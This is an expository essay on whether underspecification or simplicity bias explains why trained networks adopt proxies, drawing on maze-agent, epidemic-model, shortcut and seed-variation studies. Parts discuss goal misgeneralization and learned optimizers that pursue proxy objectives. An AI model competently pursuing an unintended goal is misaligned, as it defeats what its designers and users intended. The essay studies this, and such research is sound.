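# Underspecification and simplicity bias as explanations of why trained models adopt proxies

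## What the two explanations claim and how to tell them apart

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it does well on a set of examples. Doing well on those examples doesn't determine how the model will behave on others, and models often learn something besides what their designers intended. For example, an image classifier meant to recognize cows may rely on the grass they stand on. Researchers often explain such results in one of two ways. The first explanation, underspecification, is that many solutions fit the training data equally well, and chance and small details of training determine which one a model learns. The second, simplicity bias, is that training systematically favors simple solutions, and the unintended solution is often simpler than the intended one. The difference matters because someone who understood a consistent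 preference in training could predict what a given model will learn, whereas nobody could predict an outcome that depends on chance.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent to move through randomly generated mazes toward a yellow diagonal line. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, which in this case it got only for reaching the line. They then put the agent into mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line but no yellow line. The training rewards gave no reason to prefer either object, because "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" had earned the same reward in every training maze. The agent usually went to the gem, though Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*,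 later found in a simplified maze that repeating the training could change the preference.

If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, color is a proxy, a feature or goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. (If the designer had wanted yellow things, shape would be the proxy and reaching the gem would be a success.) The test mazes are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ systematically from the training data. The agent still navigates them efficiently, but to the wrong object. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those in training. Getting stuck in a corner would be a different and less interesting failure.

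The training pipeline consists of the mazes, the network's architecture, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the optimizer's settings and the order of any stages. Each run of a pipeline also has a random seed, a number that fixes its chance elements, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Running one pipeline with a hundred different seeds produces a hundred agents. The spread across runs is how much these agents vary in their choice between the gem and the line. If most of them go to the gem, the gem is the pipeline's shared preference.

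### The set of solutions that fit

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines the first explanation precisely. A pipeline takes data from a training distribution P and returns a predictor f from a class F of functions, chosen for low risk, which is the average error on examples from P. Developers then check f on held-out data, which are examples from P that they kept out of training. F* is the set of predictors in F whose risk is near the minimum and about equal. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. Developers cannot use held-out data to tell these predictors apart. This is a problem only when the predictors behave differently on data from outside P, as yellow-seeking and line-seeking agents do once the gem appears.

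The same paper has an example without a neural network. A standard model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. New infections arise at the rate β(I/N)S and infected people recover at the rate I/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everybody is susceptible, so the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Case counts from that period therefore determine β − 1/D but not β or D separately. For example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give growth of 0.3 a day and fit the early counts equally well. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 3% of the population is infected if D = 1 and about 40% if D = 10. The pair a fitting procedure returns depends on the value of D at which its search starts. D'Amour and colleagues varied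 the starting value and got widely different forecasts from the same data.

A model can also rely on a proxy because of what they call structural failure, where the best predictor on the training data must use the misleading feature. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had put the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, and that judgment may have drawn on information that is not in the photograph. A predictor that ignored the ink would therefore do worse on held-out photographs, so no member of F* ignores it. In use, the network is supposed to help the doctor reach the judgment, so the ink is not there yet. Changing the seed or optimizer cannot solve this problem. In the maze, by contrast, a line-seeking agent would earn full reward in training, but the pipeline may not return one.

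D'Amour and colleagues retrained models in several applied fields and found that models with nearly equal held-out scores behaved differently on tests outside the training distribution. Structural conflict alone doesn't explain this variation, because it should produce the same defects in two models from identical training. They treat the variation as the observable sign of underspecification.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) covers much of the same ground under another name. It sorts decision rules into nested sets. Some of all possible rules solve the training examples, some of those also solve held-out examples, and of those only the intended solution also works on systematically different data. A shortcut is a rule that passes the held-out test but fails on the different data. In the paper's toy example, a network must tell stars from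 moons. The stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. Shape, the number of white pixels or location would each be enough to separate them, and a plain three-layer network learned location. The nesting places the intended solution among the rules that pass the held-out test, as in underspecification. In the ink case the intended solution would fall outside F*, yet most people would call reliance on ink a shortcut too. So the word "shortcut" describes the failure without specifying its cause.

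### The rule that picks one

F* is a list of candidates, with no information about which one training will return. D'Amour and colleagues argue that the choice is arbitrary if the pipeline is sensitive only to held-out performance. In real pipelines, the architecture, loss function and optimizer also influence which solution training returns. Anything other than the data that makes a training process favor some solutions over others is called an inductive bias. (Geirhos and colleagues use the term more broadly and include the training data as a source.) Simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward simpler solutions among those that fit.

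The simplicity bias explanation needs a measure of simplicity, because without one anyone can say after the fact that whatever the network learned was the simple option. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) object that the notion had stayed vague and define a measure for artificial data. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if all the positive examples lie on one side and all the negative examples on the other, and four if positives and negatives alternate in five bands.

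With that measure they ran an experiment in which both explanations hold. In one dataset every feature had five bands, so all were equally simple and equally predictive, and networks with different initial weights came to rely on different features. Another dataset had a simpler, one-piece feature with added noise, alongside many noiseless features with seven bands. Every network trained on it relied on the one-piece feature, regardless of its initial weights.

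In a related test, noise limited the one-piece feature to 95% accuracy, while each seven-band feature allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the one-piece feature and got about 95% on test data, although networks of the same kind reached 100% when the researchers removed that feature. A predictor with 5% error is not in F* when one with no error is available, so a preference for simplicity can lead training to a predictor outside F*. Neither underspecification nor structural failure describes this case.

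The words "could return" in the definition of underspecification are also ambiguous. In the narrow reading, they cover only what one fixed pipeline returns under different seeds, so a pipeline that yields yellow-seekers every time would not be underspecified with respect to color and shape. In the broad reading, they cover every solution in the model class with equal risk. D'Amour and colleagues lean toward the broad reading when they discuss their results. They say that changing only seeds understates the problem, and they conjecture that varying initialization schemes, optimizers, batch sizes and the like would reveal a far larger F*. In the broad reading, an underspecified pipeline can still have a very strong shared preference, so the dispute is over how much seeds and details determine which solution comes out and how much a shared preference does.

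*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), an early work on learned goals, contains both ideas. It concerns models that search for ways to achieve some objective, which may be only a proxy for the training objective. The paper argues that if the training environment cannot distinguish many objectives, most models that do well will have a wrong one, because many wrong objectives fit. It also expects simplicity bias in almost all training methods, but uses it to explain why a compact search procedure might arise. A strong simplicity bias undermines the counting argument, because counting objectives predicts the outcome only if training picks among them fairly evenly. Whether the bias favors the intended objective depends on whether that objective is simpler than its rivals. Langosco and colleagues expect that it often will not be, since proxies tend to be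 easier to learn because they may use simpler features or bring more frequent reward.

### Four cases and what each predicts

A model could follow a proxy because of the random seed, an arbitrary detail of the pipeline that has the same effect in every run, a preference for simplicity, or data that leave no alternative. Retraining the model should give different results depending on the cause.

| What decides | Same pipeline, new seeds | Changed pipeline | Added data in which the proxy and the intended goal disagree |
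|---|---|---|---|
| The seed | Solutions differ between runs | The shares may shift, but a split is likely to remain | A little should end the split |
| An arbitrary detail of the pipeline | Runs agree | The solution changes with that detail and survives other changes | A little should outweigh the detail |
| A preference for simplicity | Runs agree | The solution survives most changes, unless they alter which feature is simpler | It may take a lot |
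| The data | Runs agree | Every pipeline that fits well uses the proxy | It must be enough to change which predictor is best |

Of the explanations in the table, only the one based on the random seed predicts that different runs will adopt different proxies. Disagreement between runs is therefore good evidence that the seed matters. Agreement is weak evidence for any one of the other explanations, because a paper that reports the same proxy under every seed has ruled out only the seed.

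The distinction between the seed and a pipeline detail is less sharp than it seems. In the epidemic example, a programmer who always starts the search at the same D will keep getting much the same forecast, while one who draws the starting value at random will get a spread of forecasts, even though the data are equally uninformative in both cases. D'Amour and colleagues showed that the spread depends on which distribution the starting value is drawn from.

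Pipeline details can also be hard to notice. Ramanauskas and Şimşek discovered that the original maze software shrank each image from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent received it, and that the shrinking made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. A detail like that could push every run toward the gem without any preference for color over shape. (They removed the difference, and the first agent they trained afterwards still preferred the gem, so it cannot have been the whole cause.)

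An "arbitrary" outcome can still be predictable. Path dependence is the sensitivity of a model's final behavior to the details of its training pipeline, including the order of the stages. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents from over 100 pipelines and found that their preferences depended on the whole pipeline, in a way regular enough to model.

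A preference for simplicity, unlike an effect of one pipeline detail, should persist when the details change. Shah and colleagues found the same reliance on the simplest feature across several architectures, three optimizers and four activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each unit of a network), which is hard to attribute to any one set-up. This test does not separate the two perfectly, because the architecture helps determine what is simple. In the star-and-moon task, a fully connected network could easily pick up location, but a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, would by design not have taken that shortcut. The starting weights can also matter. When Shah and colleagues took a network that already relied on seven-band features and added a one-piece feature to the data, further training reduced the old reliance considerably but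 did not always remove it.

More data of the original kind helps in none of the four cases, because the proxy still works on it. Data in which the proxy and the intended goal disagree can help, and the amount needed roughly indicates how strong the preference for the proxy is. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agents learned to run right and generally ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the noisy dataset of Shah and colleagues, the one-piece feature gave no information about the label in 10% of the examples, yet the networks fitted most of those training examples without using the banded features. The tasks are too different to compare 2% with 10% directly, but a few contrary examples evidently don't guarantee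 that a model will stop relying on the proxy.

One test for structural failure is whether held-out performance falls when the model is kept from using the proxy. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if the problem is underspecification, a constraint that steers training away from the proxy should not reduce held-out performance. When they removed the time-of-day information from a model that predicts kidney injury, it did just as well on held-out patients. In the skin photographs, where the failure is structural, removing the ink should reduce performance.

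### Two proxies in numbers

Suppose every run of a pipeline ends in a model that follows either proxy A or proxy B, and let p be the share of runs that end in A. The uncertainty about the next run, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 50% this is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. At 95% it is 0.29 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08. The seed can change the solution in all three pipelines, and a researcher who trained enough models could show this in each. But someone who always guesses A is right half the time with the 50% pipeline and 19 times in 20 with the 95% one. The share of runs that reach A therefore matters more than the fact that seeds can change the solution.

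Suppose one pipeline yields A in 95% of runs and another yields A in 5%, and the two are weighted equally. If A is scored as 1 and B as 0, A has a 50% share of all runs, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance within each pipeline is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The remaining 0.2025, or 81% of the total, lies between the pipelines. Learning which pipeline produced a model reduces uncertainty about the outcome from 1 bit to 0.29 bits. A researcher who pooled all the runs without tracking their origin would see an even split and might well conclude that chance decides the outcome, even though most of the variation comes from a difference in set-up that somebody chose.

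If the second pipeline also yielded A in 95% of runs, none of the variance would lie between pipelines. A preference for simplicity should produce this pattern if the same feature is simpler for both pipelines. Structural failure would produce a similar pattern, so we would still need to check how much held-out performance is lost by avoiding A. If both pipelines yielded A in 50% of runs, there would again be no variance between them, but each new run would be equally likely to yield A or not. The 81% therefore depends on which pipelines are included and how they are weighted. Adding ten more pipelines that all favor A, for example, would change it.

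Telling these situations apart takes many runs. A pipeline that yields A in 95% of runs will produce ten A's in a row about 60% of the time, and one that yields A in 99% of runs will do so about 90% of the time, so ten matching models barely distinguish the two. For a 95% chance of seeing B at least once, a researcher needs 59 runs if B appears in 5% of runs, and 299 if it appears in 1%. That is practical with toy mazes, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider it infeasible for frontier models. There, an observer may have only one finished model, and the 95% pipeline is only 1.9 times as likely as the 50% one to produce a model that follows A.

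## Theory: how training could favor one solution among many that fit

One equation with two unknowns can show both underspecification and a consistent preference. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two features, x₁ and x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and a target of 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit exactly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). More examples don't narrow down the weights if x₂ is always twice x₁. When x₂ is not twice x₁, the solutions give different predictions. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the weights (5, 0) predict 5 and the weights (1, 2) predict 1. D'Amour and colleagues give underdetermined linear systems, which have more unknowns than independent equations, as a plain case of underspecification.

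Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Here that direction is always a multiple of (1, 2), because a change in w₂ moves the prediction twice as far as the same change in w₁. Weights that start at (0, 0) therefore stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), and the only exact solution on that line is (1, 2). This solution has the smallest norm, √(w₁² + w₂²), of all the solutions. Its norm is about 2.2, compared with about 3.2 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0).

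The same thing happens in every underdetermined linear system that has an exact solution. Each step is a combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain such a combination, and exactly one solution has that form. Every other solution is this one plus a component at right angles to all the training inputs, which makes the weight vector longer without changing any training prediction.

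Gradient descent never changes that component, so its value in the starting weights remains at the end. For example, a start at (2, −1) leads to (3, 1). Random starting weights give solutions scattered around (1, 2), so runs of this tiny model share a bias toward that solution but still vary.

The preference also depends on the units. With weights (1, 2), x₁ contributes 1 to the prediction of 5 and x₂ contributes 4. Recording x₂ in units twice as large changes its value from 2 to 1. The smallest-norm solution then becomes (2.5, 2.5), and the features contribute equally. The change of units doesn't make either feature a better guide to the target, so the model relies more on x₂ in the original version only because its numbers are bigger.

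### How often random weights produce each function

Neural networks are not linear, and no equally simple formula gives the solution that training reaches. One influential theory starts from untrained networks. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, set a network's weights at random many times and recorded which function it computed each time. Many settings of the weights compute the same function. P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, or roughly the share of the space of possible weights that f occupies. According to the argument from volume, training moves through this space and is far more likely to end up in a large region than in a tiny one, and the large regions belong to simple functions.

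The reason to expect simple functions there is a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived for maps from inputs to outputs in general. For a network, the input is a setting of the weights and the output is a function:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the complexity of f in bits. Ideally it would be the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes f. No procedure can find that length in general, so researchers use an estimate, often the compressed size of f's table of outputs. The constants a and b depend on the map and not on f. The constant a is positive and sets how much the upper bound on P(f) falls with each extra bit of complexity, while b raises or lowers the bound for all functions alike.

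The bound follows from a counting argument. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1,024 functions can have a probability of 1/1,024 or more. Anyone who knows the map can list these functions in order and identify each with a 10-bit number, so a function that common has a complexity of at most about 10 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the map. A function that needs far more bits must therefore be rarer. The argument requires a simple map, because a complicated map could have a complicated function built in, making that function common. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* lists two further conditions under which researchers expect the bias: there should be many possible outputs, and far more inputs than outputs.

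This is only an upper bound. A network that produced every function equally often would satisfy it, and Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument gives the form any bias will take but doesn't prove that a map is biased. A simple function can also be much less probable than the bound allows. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, the total probability of outputs far below the bound is limited, but a particular function could still be among them. The intended solution to a task could therefore be short to describe and still almost never be produced by random weights.

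The bias therefore has to be measured, and Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with a network that had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, which allows 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They sampled as many as 10 billion random settings of the weights. Some functions came up repeatedly, although the chance of seeing any function twice would have been less than one in a billion billion if all functions were equally likely. All the frequent functions had low complexity. The choice of distribution for the random weights made very little difference. From a fitted curve, they estimate that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although 10 billion draws can directly show only the top ten or so. With a larger network, they again found that the more probable labelings of 1,000 photographs were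 simpler.

### Favored one by one, outnumbered together

Suppose that a = 1, b = 0 and every function reaches its ceiling. A 10-bit function then has probability 2⁻¹⁰, and a 20-bit function has probability 2⁻²⁰, which is 1,024 times smaller. If one 10-bit function and 1,024 20-bit functions all fit the data, the 20-bit functions together are as probable as the 10-bit one. Half of all training runs would return the simple function, and the other half would be divided among the complicated ones, each of which would turn up about once in 2,048 runs. The seed would still decide whether a given run finds the simple function, even though that function is much more probable than any one of the others.

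If training picks among the fitting functions in proportion to their volume, the share of runs that end in f is

P(f) / (the sum of P(g) over all functions g that fit).

In this fraction, underspecification means that the sum has many terms, and simplicity bias makes some terms much larger than others. With only two candidates, training would choose the simpler one in 67% of runs if it were one bit simpler, 97% if it were five bits simpler and 99.9% if it were ten. A gap of a few bits would therefore be enough for a large majority of runs to reach the same solution. With no gap, simplicity doesn't favor either candidate, as Shah and colleagues found with their equally simple features.

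The number of competing functions grows quickly with complexity, since about 2^K functions have a complexity of K bits. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) point out that if each of these functions has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. They measured a nearly flat distribution in networks whose random weights had a standard deviation of 1. In networks with tanh activation functions, they could weaken the bias toward simple functions by raising the standard deviation to 8. They estimate that the simplest functions were then still 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complicated functions were so numerous that random weights mostly produced those.

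They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and picking one at random would do no better than chance on the test inputs. The networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than those with the weaker one on simple targets, but both did badly on very complicated targets. The researchers trained from 1,000 sets of initial weights for each target. Even the networks with the stronger simplicity bias learned many different functions across these runs, and the most common function was usually simpler than the target.

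The calculation by Mingard, Rees and colleagues also shows that more training data reduces a simple proxy's advantage only if the proxy is sometimes wrong on that data. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs has probability (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random training examples without error. They multiplied this probability by how often untrained networks produce functions of each complexity, and the product predicted fairly well the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. Suppose a 10-bit proxy is wrong on 5% of training inputs and a 20-bit intended solution is never wrong. The proxy starts out 1,024 times as likely as the intended solution, but this ratio falls by 5% with each example, so the two become equally likely after about 135 examples.

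### Trained networks compared with random ones

All of this assumes that training selects solutions roughly in proportion to their volume, although nobody trains a network by trying random weights. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a million networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a form of gradient descent that calculates each step from a small batch of examples. Each network learned to tell odd from even digits using 10,000 handwritten images, and they recorded how it labeled 100 other images. They counted each pattern of 100 labels as one function, so about 10³⁰ functions were compatible with perfect training accuracy.

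The comparison required random networks that happened to label all 10,000 training images correctly. Such networks are too rare to find by random sampling, so a million functions were drawn instead from a Gaussian process, a mathematical stand-in for random networks that is exact when the layers are infinitely wide. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both samples, and their frequencies usually agreed within a factor of ten. The functions found in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. On average, the trained networks mislabeled 1.88% of the 100 images and the draws mislabeled 1.61%. Agreement was similar for other optimizers, network types and datasets, including film reviews and pictures of clothing.

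This is good evidence about how networks behave on ordinary held-out data, but it is little evidence about whether they rely on proxies, because the 100 images came from the same collection as the training images. A network that relied on a proxy and one that relied on the intended feature would count as the same function if they gave those images the same labels.

### Paying for complexity with data

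A proxy is often simpler than the intended solution but a slightly worse guide to the training labels. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a rule for when a network will switch from one to the other. They treat training as compression. Imagine sending somebody the labels of N examples when they already have the inputs. The sender can transmit a model first and then spend further bits on the labels, using the model's predictions to save space. A label to which the model gives probability q costs log₂(1/q) bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.07 bits at 95%. If the labels are noisy, even the best possible predictor has to spend something on them. The bits a model needs beyond that are its excess cost. In this account, called the minimum description length principle, the learner settles on the model with the lowest value of

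model cost + N × excess cost per example.

The bits that describe the model count once, while the excess bits needed to encode the data count again with every example. Say a proxy takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.05 excess bits per example, and the intended solution takes 600 bits and needs no excess bits. With 1,000 examples the proxy's total is 150 bits against 600, so the learner uses the proxy. The totals are equal at N = 10,000, because 100 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 600, and beyond that the intended solution has the smaller total. If contrary examples raised the proxy's excess to 0.1 bits per example, the totals would be equal at 5,000. If the proxy fits the training data perfectly, the totals stay at 100 and 600 for every N, and the learner never switches. The volume argument led to the same conclusion because the logarithm of P(f)(1 − ε)^m also combines a fixed penalty for complexity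 with a penalty that grows with the number of examples.

Marty and colleagues tested the rule by training networks to decide whether a colored handwritten digit was 5 or higher. Shape always gave the answer, while color gave it in 75% of images because the other quarter came from an "environment" in which red and green had swapped meanings. Relying on color alone therefore takes about 0.81 extra bits per image, the entropy of a 75–25 split. The networks relied mainly on color when they had few training images and moved to shape when they had more, as the rule predicts.

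To predict where the switch would come, the researchers estimated the model cost of each feature in bits. They altered the data so that only that feature carried information about the label, trained networks on more and more examples, and added up how much worse the predictions were along the way than at the end. A feature that a network learns from few examples has a low model cost. They repeated the experiment with colors of different reliability and with other variations, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switching points. The main discrepancy was that the networks moved gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the idealized learner switches all at once.

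In another version of the task, more data made the networks less robust. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could be right at most 85% of the time, and made the two environments equally common, so color alone was useless. They also put a watermark in the last column of pixels, chosen from 50 random patterns in one environment and 50 different ones in the other. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could work out the environment and then read the label off the color, including the flipped labels. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on shape. With more data, memorizing the watermarks became worthwhile, and the networks relied less on shape. These networks did better on data of the same kind but depended on patterns that would be missing from any new environment. This is a structural failure, like the reliance on surgical ink. In this case, simplicity bias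 favored the intended solution and delayed the failure.

The predictions match the observations impressively well, but the match covers a narrow range of cases. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the theory compares solutions that use entirely separate features. Marty and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs for small datasets and three for datasets of more than 500 images, so the results describe the typical network and not the spread across runs. It is unclear whether the rule would explain why the networks of Shah and colleagues kept relying on a feature with 95% accuracy when others allowed 100%. It could explain this only if the better features were too complex for the amount of data, and nobody has measured their complexity in this way.

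### Volume or the optimizer

In the linear system, the preference seems to come from the path that gradient descent takes, while in the volume argument it exists before training starts. These explanations can be hard to separate. If we draw both weights from the same bell curve around zero and keep only the draws that satisfy the earlier equation, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the remaining weights form a bell curve along the line of solutions, centered at (1, 2). If we instead run gradient descent from random draws and keep all the results, they form exactly the same bell curve, because gradient descent changes only the component of the weights perpendicular to the line. Very wide networks can behave much like linear models during training, so we should expect some agreement between trained and randomly sampled networks of that kind.

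The evidence for volume is still considerable. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that several optimizers most often reached the same few functions, which would be odd if each optimizer's path were the main influence. Valle Pérez and colleagues also cite experiments in which plain gradient descent and SGD produced networks whose generalization differed by at most a few percent, and others in which networks trained without any gradients generalized well. When Mingard, Rees and colleagues changed the spread of the random initial weights but kept the same optimizer, performance on simple targets fell sharply. The change alters the starting point of training as well as the volumes, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of volume. More convincingly, a calculation from untrained networks and the data matched the trained networks in both settings.

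No theorem guarantees that SGD selects solutions in proportion to their volume. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the idea an informal assumption. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives one condition under which it would be approximately true. Small batches make each step of SGD noisy. If the noise stayed constant during training and were equally strong in every direction, which need not be the case in real training, SGD would behave like a standard method for drawing random samples of weights that fit the data. The chance of ending in a given low-error region would then depend on the region's total probability, so broad regions would have an advantage over narrow ones.

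Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues also measured differences between SGD and a theoretical version of gradient descent that takes infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. About a third of the SGD results were functions that never appeared in the theoretical version's sample, and the researchers suspect that step size is the reason. They also found that batch size and learning rate (the size of each step) slightly change how often networks reach each function. They regard these as second-order effects. That seems fair for generalization, but a change that barely affects held-out errors could still greatly affect which proxy a network adopts, since proxies needn't affect held-out errors at all.

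Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent can itself favor a simple feature over others that fit equally well. They consider data with two classes and many features. One feature separates the classes with a single threshold, and some others separate them perfectly but need a more complicated boundary. The theorem applies to an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and requires the threshold to separate the classes by a wide enough margin. If gradient descent converges under these and some technical conditions, the trained network uses only the one-threshold feature, regardless of the random seed or the number of other features. The proof relies on an earlier result that this kind of training leads to the maximum-margin classifier. For weights of a fixed total size, this classifier gives the highest possible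 score to its lowest-scoring training example.

The theorem applies when the starting weights are of a size that lets the network learn new features from the data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues concede that their theory is weakest in this setting, because the Gaussian processes used to calculate volumes don't learn features and networks trained with SGD probably do. They suggest that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the initial simplicity bias. Volume is therefore a good first explanation for small networks, but how much of it carries over to large ones is an open question. If volume matters most, a developer could estimate which solutions a network is likely to learn before training it, and changing the optimizer would rarely change the proxy. If the optimizer matters most, those estimates could be wrong, and its settings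 would be another thing to record and vary.

### What counts as simple

The studies so far agree that training favors simple solutions, but they don't measure the same thing.

| Measure | A solution is simple if | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | small weights are enough | the analysis of linear systems |
| Straight pieces | its boundary needs few of them | Shah and colleagues |
| Compressed size | its table of outputs compresses well | Valle Pérez and colleagues; Mingard, Rees and colleagues |
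| Critical sample ratio | few inputs lie close to one with a different label | Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues |
| Input dimension | its output depends on few directions in the input | Morwani and colleagues |
| Learning cost | a network learns it from few examples | Marty and colleagues |

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures of complexity on their seven-input functions and found that the measures correlate but differ in which regularities they detect. The function that outputs "yes" when an odd number of its seven inputs are "yes" shows how much they can differ. A programmer can write it in one short line. But changing any single input reverses the output, so the function is as complex as possible on a measure based on sensitivity to small changes. Its formula is long in a language that has only "and", "or" and "not", but short in one that also has "exclusive or".

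Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes this length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The constant is negligible for very long programs, but if a proxy takes 100 bits and the intended solution takes 600, a constant of several hundred bits could make the intended solution the simpler of the two.

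Learning cost avoids this problem because it uses the network itself as the language. Marty and colleagues measured how quickly a network learns each feature alone and used this to predict which feature it would use when both were available. Their predictions were probably so accurate because the measure came from the network itself. The result connects one fact about training to another and agrees with theories that explain the choice of features by learning speed, but it doesn't show that networks prefer what a person would call simple. Learning cost also can't be worked out from the task alone. Researchers have to train networks on each candidate solution separately, so they need to know the candidates in advance.

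The number of bits a solution requires also depends on what the network has already learned. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, an earlier stage of training on broad data, can reduce the bits a complicated solution requires because the model already contains most of what it needs. In the example above, if pretraining cut the intended solution from 600 bits to 200, the learner would switch to it from the proxy at 2,000 examples instead of 10,000. If pretraining cut it to 80 bits, the intended solution would require fewer bits than the proxy from the start, and the learner would prefer it even to a proxy that fits the training data perfectly.

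## Training the same model many times with different random seeds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained a small network a million times, which let them count how often it learned each function. Larger models take too much compute to train that many times. Most studies of them use between five and a hundred runs, which is too few to list all the solutions that training can reach but enough to show whether the seed changes a model's behavior.

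In all their case studies of neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues train a model several times, changing only the random seed (in one study they also vary part of the architecture). They confirm that the models score about equally on held-out data, then compare them on stress tests, which use specially chosen inputs to check behavior that the held-out data don't test. Some stress tests score groups within the usual test set separately, such as patients with different skin types. Others use data from a new source, such as a camera that took none of the training images. A third kind changes one detail of an input, such as "a man" to "a woman", and compares the outputs.

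A wider spread on the stress test doesn't by itself prove that the models learned different things, because scores on a small test set vary by chance. D'Amour and colleagues therefore look for systematic differences between the models. They also check whether the held-out score predicts the stress-test score. If it did, the models would not be equally good on the training distribution, and developers could use the held-out score to pick the ones that do better on the stress test.

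### Case studies in four fields

The table gives their main figures for images and language, with standard deviations across runs in parentheses.

| Task and model | Runs | Held-out data | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.9% correct (0.11) | Pixelated: 19.7% (2.4). Contrast: 9.1% (0.8). ObjectNet: 25.9% (0.2) |
| Object recognition, BiT | 30 | 86.2% correct (0.09) | Pixelated: 55.5% (0.8). Contrast: 46.2% (1.9). ObjectNet: 52.0% (0.5) |
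| Sentence similarity, BERT | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with gender statistics: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Pronoun resolution, BERT | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with gender statistics: 0.26 to 0.51 |

ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier. BiT is a larger one pretrained on a much bigger image collection, and all 30 BiT runs start from the same pretrained weights. The stress tests use photographs with simulated damage, such as pixelation or altered contrast, and ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in varied settings. For ResNet-50, the spread in accuracy between runs is more than 20 times as large on pixelated photographs as on the ordinary test set, but only about three times as large on brightened ones. Held-out accuracy hardly predicts which models do best on damaged images, and a model that does well on one kind of damage isn't reliably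 better on another.

BiT is far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test, but its runs don't always agree more closely. They vary less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast. This may be partly because ResNet-50 gets only 9% of the altered-contrast images right, which leaves little room for its runs to differ.

The medical evidence is weaker. Ten models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs differed only in the random weights at the start of fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a pretrained model to a task. Their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on images from familiar cameras (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. D'Amour and colleagues also compared the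 accuracy of ten skin-condition classifiers across skin types. After accounting for chance, they found a suggestive difference for only one of the four types tested (p = 0.03). Even if the seed has no effect, four independent tests have about an 11% chance of producing at least one result that extreme. The researchers call this analysis exploratory.

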